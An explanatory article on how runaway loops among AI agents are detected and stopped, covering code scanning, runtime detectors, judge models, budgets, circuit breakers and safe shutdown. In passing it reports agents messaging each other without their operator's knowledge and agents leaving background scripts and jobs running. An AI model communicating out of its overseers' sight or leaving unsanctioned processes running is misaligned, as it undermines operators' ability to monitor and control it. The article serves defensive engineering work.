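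A lack of monitoring software is probably not the main problem. In a 2026 LangChain survey cited by TinyFish, 89% of teams with agents in production had tools for observing them, while only 52% ran formal evaluations. LangChain serves this market with tools for building agents, and its figures don't show how often anyone looks at the monitoring screens. Agents can also communicate in places their operator doesn't monitor. In OpenAI's security incident of July 2026, agents exchanged messages without the company's knowledge.

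Reading a sample of conversations is a sensible precaution, but it catches rare loops slowly. If the company with 1,000 conversations a day has one that loops and an employee reads 20 at random, the employee has a 2% chance of opening the looping one. If the loop continues for eleven days and the employee reads a new sample each day, the chance of having opened it at least once is still only

1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 20%

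The employee must then read enough of the conversation to recognise the loop.

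## How can a loop be found before or during a run?

Before a run, a program can search an agent system's source code for cycles that no limit covers. During a run, a detector can look for repeated calls, repeated versions of a shared file, similar messages or a lack of progress. Unlike an employee who reads 20 conversations a day, software can check every run. But each method misses some kinds of loop, and if loops are rare, most alarms will be false even with an accurate detector.

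### Searching the code before a run

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan to find places where agents could repeat costly steps without a limit. It uses static analysis, which means it reads the source code without running it. Simply searching the code for loops would miss many of these places, because the loop is often inside a framework. For example, a developer may only register two agents for a group chat, and the framework then passes their messages back and forth.

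IAL-Scan first translates each project into a common set of facts. These include every loop and routing decision, every call to a model, tool or agent, every change to stored data such as the message history, and every limit or exit. It has built-in descriptions of eight frameworks, so it can record the same fact from code that looks different. For example, it can recognize a limit on steps whether it is called `max_turns`, as in OpenAI's framework, or `max_iterations`, as in LangChain.

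IAL-Scan then connects the relevant facts in a graph, with arrows for ordinary program flow, handoffs, tool calls and retries. A feedback path appears as a group of points where any point can reach all the others by following the arrows. IAL-Scan keeps the groups that an agent can enter and that contain agent actions, costly calls or growing data. It discards cycles that are normally harmless, such as code that fetches search results page by page.

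For each remaining cycle, IAL-Scan identifies what controls whether it continues, such as a counter, a tool's result or the model's output. It then checks whether an effective bound covers the whole cycle. In one example from the open-source project bisheng, the program calls a model. If the model requests a web search, the program adds the request to the message history and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model stops requesting tools. IAL-Scan records this as an exit but not as a bound, because it depends on the model's output. The code also contains a break command, but it only exits a smaller loop inside the main one.

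Finally, a language model reviews the candidates and can only remove them. It may suggest removing a candidate because it has a limit that the earlier steps missed, or because the code only runs in tests. IAL-Scan accepts the suggestion only if the relevant code supports it.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub. It found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced them to 74 reports. Two researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six had effective but indirect bounds. For example, a framework's default setting limited one supervising agent to three iterations. The 14 agent-to-agent conversations that had no turn limit came from 13 projects.

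The 47 projects that could loop without a limit are 0.7% of the total, but this percentage doesn't measure how often runs loop without one. Projects outside the 47 can have incidents too. For example, IAL-Scan would not flag the online shop's agents if they had a limit of fifty reviews, even if they wasted all fifty. Public projects on GitHub may also differ from companies' private systems.

### How reliable the search is

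To see which parts of IAL-Scan matter, Hou and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran the rest on the 264 projects.

| Version of IAL-Scan | Candidates | Reports after the model's review | Confirmed failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 340 | 74 | 68 |
| Without descriptions of frameworks | 910 | 276 | 61 |
| Without the test for agent actions | 1,453 | 87 | 62 |
| Without the test for bounds | 365 | 70 | 60 |
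| Without the filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 |
| Without the model's review | 340 | 340 | 68 |

False reports rise from 6 to 215 without the descriptions of frameworks, and to 272 without the model's review. Removing the test for bounds adds only 25 candidates, which is surprising for a tool designed around that test. Perhaps GPT-5.5 recognises most of the bounds by itself.

The lower numbers of confirmed failures are harder to interpret because the model's review varies between runs. Hou and colleagues ran the complete version three times, and it found 68, 64 and 60 of the failures, so a version that finds 60 to 62 may be no worse at finding failures. The complete version's perfect score in the table is also partly circular, since the list of 68 came from that same run. With other models as reviewers, IAL-Scan kept 41 to 54 of the 68.

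To look for failures that IAL-Scan had missed, the researchers compared it with two simpler methods. Codex, which examined each whole project, found 50 of the 68 failures, and GPT-5.5, which read the files one by one, found 23. Both had a limit of three minutes per project, and Codex timed out or failed on 75 projects. Together they reported 239 places that IAL-Scan had not, and manual review confirmed seven of them as real failures. The seven included tool loops that developers had written by hand and agent conversations with no effective limit.

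If IAL-Scan had missed only those seven failures, it would have found 68 of 75, or 91%. The true share is probably lower, because the comparison left out the 6,285 projects in which IAL-Scan found no candidate.

Hou and colleagues deliberately exclude loops that are useless only because of what the messages mean. A useful review and an endless argument about two sentences can have identical code, so no one can tell them apart by reading the code. IAL-Scan also analyses one project at a time. It would probably miss a loop that two programs from different teams form through a shared folder, since neither project contains the whole cycle.

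### Why no program can find every endless loop

Better analysis can't remove all these errors, because no program can determine in every case whether another program will stop. This result goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing's work in 1936. The usual proof starts by assuming that a perfect checker exists. It takes the text of any program and any input, and always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever".

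A programmer could use this checker to build a program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop or run forever when given its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if the result is "stops", and stops if the result is "runs forever".

Suppose the programmer runs Contrary on its own text. If the checker outputs "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if it outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

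The proof doesn't rule out a checker that is right about many programs, such as a loop that counts to five and stops. The proof also doesn't apply to a closed system with finite memory, which must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state. But a real computer has far too many possible states to check this way, and agents aren't a closed system, because whether they stop can depend on an email that hasn't arrived yet.

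IAL-Scan checks whether a cycle has a bound rather than predicting whether the agents will stop, so it may report a cycle that the model would always end by approving the third draft.

A fixed limit, such as 50 model calls per run, avoids the problem because it doesn't require predicting whether the next call would produce an answer. As long as each call also has a time limit, every run ends. But the limit also stops a run that would have finished successfully at call 60.

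### Repeated calls

Loops are easier to detect during a run than before it, because the detector can examine what the agents have done. The simplest kind of detector looks for identical tool calls. It converts each call's tool name and arguments into a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical text, and counts how often each one appears. The system in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps the fingerprints of the last 20 calls and catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. The developers added this check after agents kept repeating the same call, such as trying to read a file that didn't exist. Their earlier limits on the number of steps had taken much longer to react.

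Making the same call again can be useful if the situation has changed, so *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat only if both the call and its result match an earlier step. In one of its examples, an agent counting clusters of servers searches for an unvisited server three times but never marks the server it finds. It gets the same coordinates each time, so the last two searches count as repeats. An agent that reruns its tests after a repair and gets a different result isn't looping by this definition.

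However, an agent that checks on a slow job every minute and keeps reading "still running" would count as looping, even if waiting is right. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, makes exceptions for repeated tests, planned batches of work and commands whose results vary over time.

According to OpenHands' *agent stuck detector*, the documentation for an open-source system for building agents, detection is on by default and covers five patterns:

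| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action produces the same result | 4 times |
| The same action produces an error | 3 times |
| The agent sends messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress | 3 messages |
| Two pairs of action and result alternate | 6 cycles |
| The context window repeatedly overflows | Not given |

Other systems use different thresholds. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one that asks the user a question after three identical calls in a row. The system in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reminds the agent after five identical calls and ends the run after eight that fail in the same way. Neither source reports an experiment comparing thresholds.

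Small differences in counting rules can matter as much as the threshold. The detector in AG2, a framework for multi-agent systems, gives a warning only when the most recent calls are all identical, so an agent that alternates between two calls never triggers it. By contrast, OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, keeps counting repeated calls to one tool even if the agent uses other tools in between. It also counts five identical calls in one turn as a single call, because the model hasn't yet seen the result of any of them. In both systems, a change to the inputs breaks the sequence.

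Exact matching would miss two agents that keep asking each other for clarification in slightly different words. OpenHands might also miss loops between agents because it examines only the history after the last user message. If a developer connected two agents so that each received the other's messages as user messages, every reply would presumably restart the count.

Some agents run without even this simple protection. OpenClaw, the program behind the Discord agents, leaves its main detector off by default, according to its *Tool-loop detection*. A narrower check, which is on by default, ends the run if the agent keeps making the same call with the same result after the program has shortened the history and tried again. According to a comment in the source code of Koda, another coding agent, Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection and "trust the model". This is a competitor's description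 and may be out of date.

### Repeated versions of a shared file

A detector can also calculate a hash of a shared file or database after every edit and compare it with earlier hashes. This would catch the two agents that keep changing the date format in a spreadsheet, because every second edit restores an earlier version. The detector can notice the pattern even if the agents use different tools and don't exchange messages.

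zeptoclaw, a small personal assistant program, applies a similar idea to the computer screen. It keeps the last eight fingerprints and treats three unchanged screens in a row as a sign that the agent may be stuck. This rule wouldn't work for the spreadsheet, which changes every time. The detector has to compare each version with several earlier ones, not just the last.

Hashing fails when any irrelevant detail keeps changing. In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash wrote the time of its latest check into the file it was monitoring, so every version had a new hash. A developer could leave times out of the hash, but would have to know in advance which details to omit. Hashing would also miss many of the paraphrasing cycles that Wang and colleagues found, in which the text returned to similar but not identical wording.

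### Similar messages

To recognise a repeated message in different words, a detector can convert each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. It then compares two lists, a and b, using their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that an agent is probably stuck if two consecutive actions score above 0.95. This comparison should catch agents that keep thanking each other, even if they vary the wording.

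Comparing consecutive messages may not be enough to detect a loop between two agents. The shop's analyst sends drafts and the checker sends objections, so neighbouring messages look different even when the exchange is repeating itself. The detector would have to compare messages further apart, such as message 8 with message 4. Any such comparison would probably miss Mumega's six-hour loop, because the supervisor assigned a new step each time.

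Similar messages can also be useful. A sales spreadsheet for March may closely resemble the one for April, and an agent may introduce every step in nearly the same words while it works through different files. In *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user of the coding program Cursor describes asking for an internet address in binary form. Cursor wrongly treated the long row of zeros in the address as a loop and cut off the answer.

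### Measures of progress

A progress measure gives more direct evidence of whether the task is advancing. The program might check every 20 steps whether more tests pass, fewer complaints remain open or fewer items are left on a list. While the support and billing agents kept transferring a customer, the number of open complaints would not fall, no matter how much their messages varied.

LoopGuard, a small monitoring program, applies a rough version of this method. By default it reports a problem if an agent uses tokens for ten minutes without changing a file. It would catch two coding agents that discuss a repair without making it. It would probably not catch Mumega's loop, which kept producing new files, or the shop's, in which every reply changes the note.

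A measure closer to the goal would help, but many tasks don't have an obvious one. The number of passing tests can also stay the same while an agent investigates a difficult fault. A detector that checks this number every 20 steps raises a false alarm if the agent needs 30 steps to find the cause. A longer interval would avoid that alarm but let a real loop run for longer.

### Cycles in the record of calls

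A detector can also search the trace for agents that repeatedly call each other. It represents each call as an arrow from one agent or tool to another, so repeated transfers between the support and billing agents form a loop of arrows. It would miss the two scheduled agents that share a folder, because neither calls the other. It could find that loop only if the trace also recorded which files each agent read and wrote.

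George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, tested several ways to use this record. In their system, a supervising agent directed a search agent and a stock-market agent. They gave it 525 questions with three sets of instructions, which made 1,575 runs. They labelled 57 runs as containing a bad cycle because the run hit the framework's limit or an agent kept regenerating information it already had.

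One method flagged a run if calls between the same two parts of the system were unusually frequent. Another looked for sequences of at least three steps that recurred unusually often. A third ignored the order of calls and compared the outputs of related steps using cosine similarity. The combined method looked for repeated sequences and then checked whether the outputs were similar. The table shows each method's best result, with some counts calculated from the published percentages.

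| Method | Bad cycles found, out of 57 | False alarms, out of 1,518 other runs | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent calls between the same parts | 25 | 525 | 5% |
| Repeated sequences of steps | 50 | About 114 | 30% |
| Similar outputs | 52 | 267 | 16% |
| Repeated sequences with similar outputs | 49 | About 30 | 62% |

Frequent calls were a poor sign of trouble because normal work also involved many calls. Checking for similarity found the most bad cycles, but it often confused different companies' share-price tables with one another. The combined method missed one cycle that checking sequences alone had found, but it removed about three-quarters of the false alarms.

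These results probably overstate how well all four methods work. George and colleagues chose the best thresholds using the same runs they report results on, and all the runs came from a single application. Some of the 57 bad cycles had also reached the framework's limit, so a simple counter had already caught them.

### A second model as judge

A language model can check whether the recent steps are useful. Given the shop's whole exchange, it could detect that message 8 repeats the objection in message 4, which exact matching would miss. But if the history is 200,000 tokens long, each full check by the same model would take about as much compute as another call in the loop.

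*TokenEconomizer* (2026) keeps costs down by calling its judge only after a simple rule has flagged a possible loop in a coding agent's work. The judge receives a digest of the last 24 actions, running totals and, when available, how the run's length compares with the typical length. The digest includes commands, error types and the names of edited files, but not the files' contents or the task. The judge's instructions are to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress, such as a change in the errors.

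This judge could catch an agent that keeps making slightly different edits and getting the same test failure. It would probably miss the loop in a system like Mumega's, where each step had a new assignment and nothing kept failing. A judge without access to a file's contents also can't detect that two agents are repeatedly adding and removing the same sentences.

Google's coding agent Gemini CLI also uses models to detect loops. Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* shows that, by default, loop detection is on and the number of turns in a session is unlimited. The settings list a Gemini 3 Flash model for "loop-detection" and a Gemini 3 Pro model for "loop-detection-double-check", so the larger model probably checks the smaller one's result. The documentation doesn't give the thresholds. According to Koda, whose detector is modelled on Gemini CLI's, Gemini CLI also looks for consecutive identical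 calls. It first tells the model to take a step back, and stops the run if it detects a loop again.

Naagarajan and Streif's judge called nearly every run a failure, which is a reason to test a model's verdicts before relying on them. Neither Google's documentation nor *TokenEconomizer*'s instructions to its judge show how often the verdicts are right.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even a detector with good accuracy can produce mostly false alarms if loops are rare. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 loops, and a detector catches 95% of loops but also wrongly flags 2% of normal runs. These are invented figures, since nobody knows the real share of runs that loop. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 loop and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 normal runs, or 1,998. The share of alarms that are right is

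95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

So more than 95% of the alarms are false. If an engineer spends five minutes checking each one, the false alarms alone take about 167 hours. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 normal runs.

The tests by George and colleagues show how much the share of correct alarms depends on how common loops are. Their combined method wrongly flagged about 2% of normal runs, the same as the hypothetical detector, yet 62% of its alarms were correct because 3.6% of the runs in their data contained a bad cycle. If only 1 run in 1,000 did, about 4% of the combined method's alarms would be correct, compared with about 0.5% for similarity alone.

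A second check can make alarms much more reliable. Suppose a judge reviews the invented detector's 2,093 alarms, keeps 90% of the real loops and rejects 90% of the false alarms. About 86 real loops and 200 false alarms remain, so 30% of the remaining alarms are right. This works only if the judge makes different mistakes from the detector. If both treat similarity between two companies' share prices as suspicious, the judge would reject few of the false alarms it causes.

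Long runs make the problem worse, because a detector that checks repeatedly has more chances to be wrong. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a run includes 200 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Real checks overlap, so their errors would tend to occur together and the true figure would probably be lower. Still, a detector that seems reliable in ten-minute tests could interrupt many day-long runs.

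Several studies from 2026 include runtime detectors but don't provide the figures an owner would need for this calculation. In *RADAgent* (2026), which automates the analysis of DNA sequences, a loop detector fired 14 times in six sessions, and the agent stopped repeating itself in 12 of those cases. The count can't include loops that the detector missed. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tests a detector together with other changes to the program, so any improvement may have come from those changes. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* uses the same detector in every condition, so it can't isolate the detector's effect.

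The number of false alarms an owner can tolerate depends on how much each one wastes. An unnecessary reminder to try something else uses a few dozen tokens, but stopping a healthy run could lose hours of work.

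## What stops a loop inside one system?

A loop inside one system will always stop if every pass uses up part of a fixed allowance that the agents can't refill. Most systems limit turns, time, retries or spending, but each limit often covers only one agent or one call, so a loop through several agents can run for a very long time without exceeding any limit.

A limit, unlike a detector, can stop a loop without identifying it, so it would have ended Mumega's six hours of work even though every step was new.

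### What the common limits cover

A turn limit caps how many times a program can call the model in one run, but it doesn't cap the cost, because a single call with a history of 200,000 tokens costs as much in input as 400 calls with 500 tokens each.

A time limit can apply to one call or to a whole run. A limit on one call frees an agent waiting for an answer that will never come, but the agent can then make another call. If agents exchange two messages a minute, a one-hour limit on the whole run would stop them after 120 messages. The same limit would be much less effective against the background programs in Anthropic's queue experiment, each of which could send 30 requests a second, or 108,000 in an hour.

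A retry cap limits how often a program repeats a failed call. It has no effect on most loops between agents, because their calls succeed. Velida's *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents* lists the defaults of one Microsoft library for web requests: three retries, 10 seconds per attempt and 30 seconds in total. If every attempt takes the full 10 seconds, the total limit ends the sequence before the fourth attempt starts. Loops between agents often have no such total limit.

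Frameworks use different names for their limits and count different things:

| System | Setting | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | `recursion_limit` | Steps, with everything that runs in parallel counted as one |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | `max_turns` | Passes through one run's loop, including those after a handoff |
| CrewAI | `max_iter` | An agent's iterations |
| AutoGen | Termination conditions | The conversation, which ends when a condition chosen by the developer is met |
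| Gemini CLI | Turns per session | Turns in one session, unlimited by default |

Developers can easily misjudge how much work a step limit allows. LangGraph is a framework for building agents as a network of connected steps. In the forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asks how a run with a limit of 50 could produce 77 messages. According to a reply, each model call uses one step, and so does each round of tool calls, however many tools run at once. For example, one question, 25 model messages and 51 tool results would make 77 messages in 50 steps. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, also counts any parts of the system that run in parallel as one step. If ten agents each call a model at every step, a limit of 50 allows 500 model calls.

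Setting these numbers explicitly seems safer than relying on the defaults, which may be too high for one system and too low for another.

### Budgets checked before each call

A spending budget can stop a loop if the program checks it before every call and refuses any call that would exceed it. A check after the call would be too late to prevent that call's spending. A freeCodeCamp tutorial shows such a budget, with limits of 5 turns and 15,000 tokens.

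The tutorial's check still leaves a gap. It compares the tokens used so far with the limit but ignores the size of the next call. A run that has used 14,999 tokens can therefore start a call of 200,000. A stricter check adds the highest possible cost of the next call:

amount spent + maximum cost of the next call ≤ budget

Suppose a run on Claude Sonnet 5.5 has spent $4.70 of a $5 budget and its history has reached 200,000 tokens. Without caching, the input for the next call would cost 40 cents, which is more than the 30 cents left, so the program blocks the call. The program can calculate a call's maximum cost in advance because it can measure the length of the input and cap the length of the output.

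The check also has to be outside the agents' control. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends this so that nobody can talk an agent into ignoring its budget. It suggests separate limits for each cycle, task and day. It also distinguishes between slowing down a busy system and cutting off a single runaway session, which matters because slowing a loop down only postpones its cost.

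Money is a poor measure of some kinds of damage. tianpan.co's *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* (2026) compares a 100-token call that deletes a customer's record with 50,000 tokens of reasoning that change nothing outside the program. In a token budget, the reasoning would count 500 times as much as the deletion. The post recommends a separate budget for actions, weighted by how much harm each could do. An agent might be allowed 200 model calls but only five emails, so a loop would reach the email limit long before the money ran out.

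### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker in software has three states, named after those of an electrical switch. While closed, it lets calls through and counts the failures. If too many calls fail, it opens and rejects every call immediately. After a set wait, it becomes half-open and lets a few test calls through. It closes again if they succeed and reopens for another wait if they fail.

The library that Velida describes opens its breaker when 10% of calls fail within 30 seconds. This protects a failing service from repeated requests and the caller from paying for them. Velida estimates that an agent calling a struggling database could make 50 tool calls and spend about $2 without the breaker, compared with about one cent with it, though these figures are illustrative rather than measured.

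A breaker that counts failures is unlikely to open during a loop of successful calls, because those calls lower the error rate. A breaker for this kind of loop has to respond to something else, such as the number of handoffs in one conversation or the time since the last completed task.

The half-open state is also a problem because a test call that belongs to the loop will probably succeed, and the breaker will then close and let the loop continue. Suppose a breaker opens after 20 calls and allows a test call after five minutes. A loop with two calls a minute would run for ten minutes, pause for five and start again. At 40 cents a call, it would cost $768 a day instead of the $1,152 it would cost without the breaker. A breaker for loops between agents should therefore stay open until a person has looked at the problem. Many programs described as circuit breakers for agents don't have three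 states anyway. The one in freeCodeCamp's tutorial is a pair of limits that stop the run.

Circuit breakers also appear in the main industry guidance. OWASP (2025), which publishes advice on software security, consulted more than 100 experts and practitioners for its Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026, released in December 2025. Entry ASI08 covers cascading failures, in which a fault in one agent or component causes faults in others. Velida quotes the entry's ten guidelines, one of which recommends "quotas, progress caps, circuit breakers between planner and executor". In Mumega's system, such a breaker would have sat between the supervisor that assigned steps and the workers that carried them out.

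Other ASI08 guidelines recommend slowing or pausing commands that spread unusually fast, and having a person review risky outputs before other agents receive them. Another recommends replaying the last week's recorded actions in an isolated copy of the system before giving agents more freedom, which could reveal a loop between two agents that had passed their separate tests. *OWASP ASI08*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists feedback between agents that rely on each other's outputs among the examples. But ASI08's definition starts with a malfunction, and many loops don't involve one.

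### How separate limits multiply

A turn limit on each agent may not stop a loop between agents, because a handoff can restart the count. Whether it does depends on how the developer connected the agents. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that a handoff in OpenAI's framework changes the current agent but stays inside the same run. The support and billing agents can therefore transfer the customer for at most 20 turns if they share a run with that limit. But if each agent is a separate service that starts a new run for every conversation it receives, each transfer restarts the count and the customer can go back and forth indefinitely.

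A programming mistake can have the same effect in a single service. Techrevati's *Governance Plane*, the documentation for a small library of limits, warns developers not to create a new limiter on each turn, because that would reset its counters to zero.

Limits multiply even faster when agents start other agents. Suppose a company allows each run to start ten others, to a depth of four. The original run starts 10, these start 100, and so on:

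10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 started runs

If each of the 11,110 started runs has its own $2 budget, together they can spend $22,220 without any of them overspending. With a limit of 20 turns each, they can make 222,200 model calls. Reducing the maximum depth from four to three removes 10,000 of these runs, so most of the risk is in the last level.

A depth limit alone doesn't restrict how many runs start at the same level. Bubble, a service for building apps without writing code, limits chains of automated workflows to a depth of ten by default. In an example from its manual, one workflow schedules 1,000 others, and all of them run because each has a depth of one.

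### One budget for the whole trace

A single budget for all the work that follows from one request prevents this multiplication. Every call carries the request's identifier, so calls by any agent count against the same budget. With a shared budget of 1,000 model calls, at most 1,000 of the 11,110 runs could do anything, since each would need at least one call.

While building TokenOps, an open-source system for controlling what agents spend, Microsoft found how easily agents can fail to share a budget. Its test system ran a research agent and a summarising agent in separate processes, with a limit of $2 for the whole run. Each process kept its own count, so each agent could spend $2. The system still passed every test. Microsoft fixed the problem by moving the count into one ledger that both agents read and update.

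A shared ledger can still let agents overspend if they check it at the same moment. Suppose 50 cents remain and ten agents each want to make a call that costs 40 cents. If all ten read the balance before any has paid, all ten calls go ahead and the run goes $3.50 over budget. To prevent this, the ledger must set aside the maximum cost of a call as part of each check, before it processes the next one. By default, TokenOps checks a local copy of the total and updates the shared one just after each call. This is faster, but the local copy can be slightly out of date. TokenOps also offers a strict check, which takes an extra trip over the network for each call.

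A system can divide the call allowance among its agents instead of keeping a shared ledger. An agent with 100 calls left might keep 10 for itself and give nine helpers 10 each. The helpers can divide their shares further, but the total never exceeds 100. This works even when the agents can't reach a common database. However, one helper may run out while another has calls to spare.

Both methods guarantee an end. Suppose the allowance starts at a whole number N, the program subtracts one before every call, and nothing can add to it. After N calls the allowance is zero, and the program refuses the next one. This is true whatever the models write, whichever agent has the conversation and however many helpers there are. As with any limit on calls, each call also needs a time limit.

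A budget is certain to stop a loop only if every call reduces it by at least some fixed amount. A budget of $1 would never run out if successive calls cost 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on. Prices don't normally fall like this, but some calls are free, such as those to a tool on the company's own computer. A loop of free calls wouldn't reduce a budget in dollars at all, so the program should count calls as well as money.

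Microsoft has compared TokenOps with no controls. In 27 trials based on two existing agent programs, browser-use and MetaGPT, the average cost per run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished within the budget rose from 18 to 26. That increase would be unlikely to arise by chance if the trials were independent, but it doesn't show which of TokenOps's ten policies was responsible. One of them switches to a cheaper model at about 80% of the budget, which would save money even in runs that never looped.

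The trials also provide little evidence for choosing between controls, because they didn't test a turn limit or a time limit alone. Microsoft ran them on its own system, and finishing within the budget doesn't mean that the answer was correct. The case for a shared budget therefore rests mainly on the counting argument, which doesn't need an experiment, though finding out how much useful work such a budget interrupts would require one.

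A budget for one trace doesn't stop a loop that starts a new trace on every pass. The two scheduled agents that share a folder would get a new budget every morning and every night. AWS's suggested daily limit would cap what they spend each day, but they would start again the next day. To end the loop, the files would have to carry a count of the times the agents had processed them.

### Amazon's loop detection

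AWS attaches a count of this kind to messages in Lambda, a service that runs a short program, called a function, whenever a certain event occurs. For example, a function might process each order that arrives in one queue and put the result in another. If someone mistakenly sets the function to send its results to the first queue, each result triggers the function again.

In *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande explain how the count travels with each event. Each event has a header, a line of data separate from its content. The header includes a code for the function and the number of times the function has already handled that event or one that followed from it. In their example, `43e12f0f:5` means five times. When the function sends an event onwards, AWS's software library increases the number. No language model is involved, and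 rewording the message doesn't reset the count.

After about 16 passes, Lambda stops running the function for that chain of events. It still runs the function for events from other triggers. If the owner has set up a dead-letter queue (which stores messages a system couldn't process), Lambda sends the blocked event there. According to AWS (2026), the feature is on by default and has covered all of the company's commercial regions since 31 August 2026.

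The count continues only if every part of the loop passes it on. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* lists the services that do, including its main message queues and file storage. Lambda doesn't detect loops that pass through other services, such as the database DynamoDB, or loops in functions that use old versions of the software library. Two agents on Lambda that message each other through a supported queue would therefore stop after a few dozen messages at most, but they could continue indefinitely if they used a DynamoDB table instead. Lambda also doesn't count the model calls an agent makes while a function is running.

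The threshold limits the length of a chain, not the total number of events. Because the count travels with each message, it appears to rise separately on each branch. If a function sent two messages back to its own queue every time it ran, 16 levels would allow

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 32,768 = 65,535 runs

before Lambda blocked them all. That is much better than an endless loop, but it isn't a budget.

Lambda's loop detection can also stop harmless events. When a function receives several messages in one batch, Lambda rejects the whole batch if any message's count exceeds 16. A function that is meant to trigger itself, such as one that works through a long list a page at a time, would stop after about 16 pages. Its owner can turn off detection for that function, but this also removes the protection against accidental loops.

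After Lambda stops a loop, the email and the notice on the account's status page can take up to 3.5 hours to reach the owner, and Lambda sends at most one email per function every 24 hours. A separate metric for blocked events updates immediately, so an owner who wants a fast warning has to set an alarm on it.

### What a stop can break

A low limit will stop some useful runs. If 1 in 100 useful runs needs more than 100 calls, a company with 1,000 runs a day and a limit of 100 calls will stop about ten useful runs daily. Raising the limit lets more of those runs finish, but doubling it roughly quadruples the worst-case cost.

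LangChain advises developers who unexpectedly hit LangGraph's limit to check for an infinite loop. For complex systems, it shows how to raise the limit, using 1,000 as the example. Raising the limit also makes the error disappear, so developers may be tempted to skip the check. A 1,000-call loop between two agents that write 500-token messages on Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $500 without caching.

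A run that hits its limit can also lose the work it has done. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes agents that reached the turn limit with some work apparently complete but no way to retrieve it. Retrying once produced the same error. OpenAI's framework now lets developers supply a function that returns a final answer when a run reaches the limit. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how a LangGraph program can track its remaining steps and return its results before it runs out of steps.

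Stopping an agent partway through some tasks does more harm than losing text. Suppose an agent has to refund 100 customers and the program stops it after 60. If someone restarts the task from the beginning, those 60 customers may receive two refunds. The program should record each refund under a unique number, and the payment service should refuse a number it has already processed. The program should also stop the agent between actions where possible. If it interrupts a payment, it must record the outcome as unknown so that a person can check it.

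Automatic restarts can undo a stop. Many companies run their programs under a supervisor that restarts anything that fails, because most failures are temporary. If the limit ends a run with an error and the count is only in the program's memory, the restarted run starts a new count and may resume the same conversation. Techrevati tells developers not to catch the error from its limits and retry. Lambda handles restarts better because its count is in the message. A queue may deliver a blocked message several more times, but Lambda keeps rejecting it until the queue stops delivering it.

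### How to stop safely

To stop a loop safely, the program first refuses new model calls, tool calls and helper agents for the whole trace. Stopping one agent may not be enough, since another may still be working on the last message it sent. The program should let any action already in progress finish or reach its time limit, then record the result.

The program then has to cancel whatever the agents left running or scheduled, such as Ash's two scripts and Flux's indefinite job in *Agents of Chaos*. To find these, the system needs a list of every process, scheduled job and queued message the agents created, each labelled with its trace. The agents can't reliably compile this list from memory afterwards. It is easier to make them start background work only through a tool that adds each item to the list.

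Next, the program saves the conversation, the files, the record of completed actions and the remaining allowance. If it didn't save the allowance, a resumed run would start with a full one. Saving the complete input to the last few model calls can also help, since the messages alone may not show why the agents continued.

Finally, the program sends a person a message saying what it stopped, which limit applied and what remains unfinished. The message must not go anywhere that would trigger the agents again. If the online shop's program filed it as a ticket in a queue that a support agent reads, the ticket could start a new exchange. AWS similarly warns that sending blocked Lambda events to a queue that triggers the same function creates another loop.

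Only someone responsible for the system should be able to resume a halted run. TokenOps refuses every further call on a halted run until an operator allows it, and no language model takes part in that decision. The agents shouldn't be able to approve their own restart. Nor should people who can only send them messages, because in *Agents of Chaos* a participant with no authority over Ash and Flux started all four attempts at a loop. Before resuming, the operator should fix whatever kept the exchange going, such as the checker's lack of a record of earlier objections, and grant a small new allowance rather than the original one.

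If agents handle urgent customer requests, halting all the agents because of one looping conversation could do more harm than the loop. Microsoft's system therefore tries to correct a run first, for example by telling the model to answer with the information it has. If that fails, it halts only that run, so other customers still get their answers. The company running the agents also needs someone available day and night to take over a stopped conversation, or the customer may have to wait until morning.

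## What stops a loop between agents of different owners?

A loop between agents of different owners stops when one owner's agent stops replying, or when the messages carry a limit that every owner's agent enforces. Any owner can stop the loop alone, because it has to pass through that owner's agent, though it is hard to know when to do so. Email, internet routing and content networks all have rules for this, but the main protocols for connecting AI agents leave such limits to the agents' developers.

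### What each owner can see

A company that owns all the agents in a loop can read the whole trace and give the agents a shared budget. When two companies own the agents, they usually can't do either. Each sees what its own agent sends and receives, but not the other agent's prompt, history or instructions, and neither can cap what the other spends. With three companies, one may not know that the third is involved.

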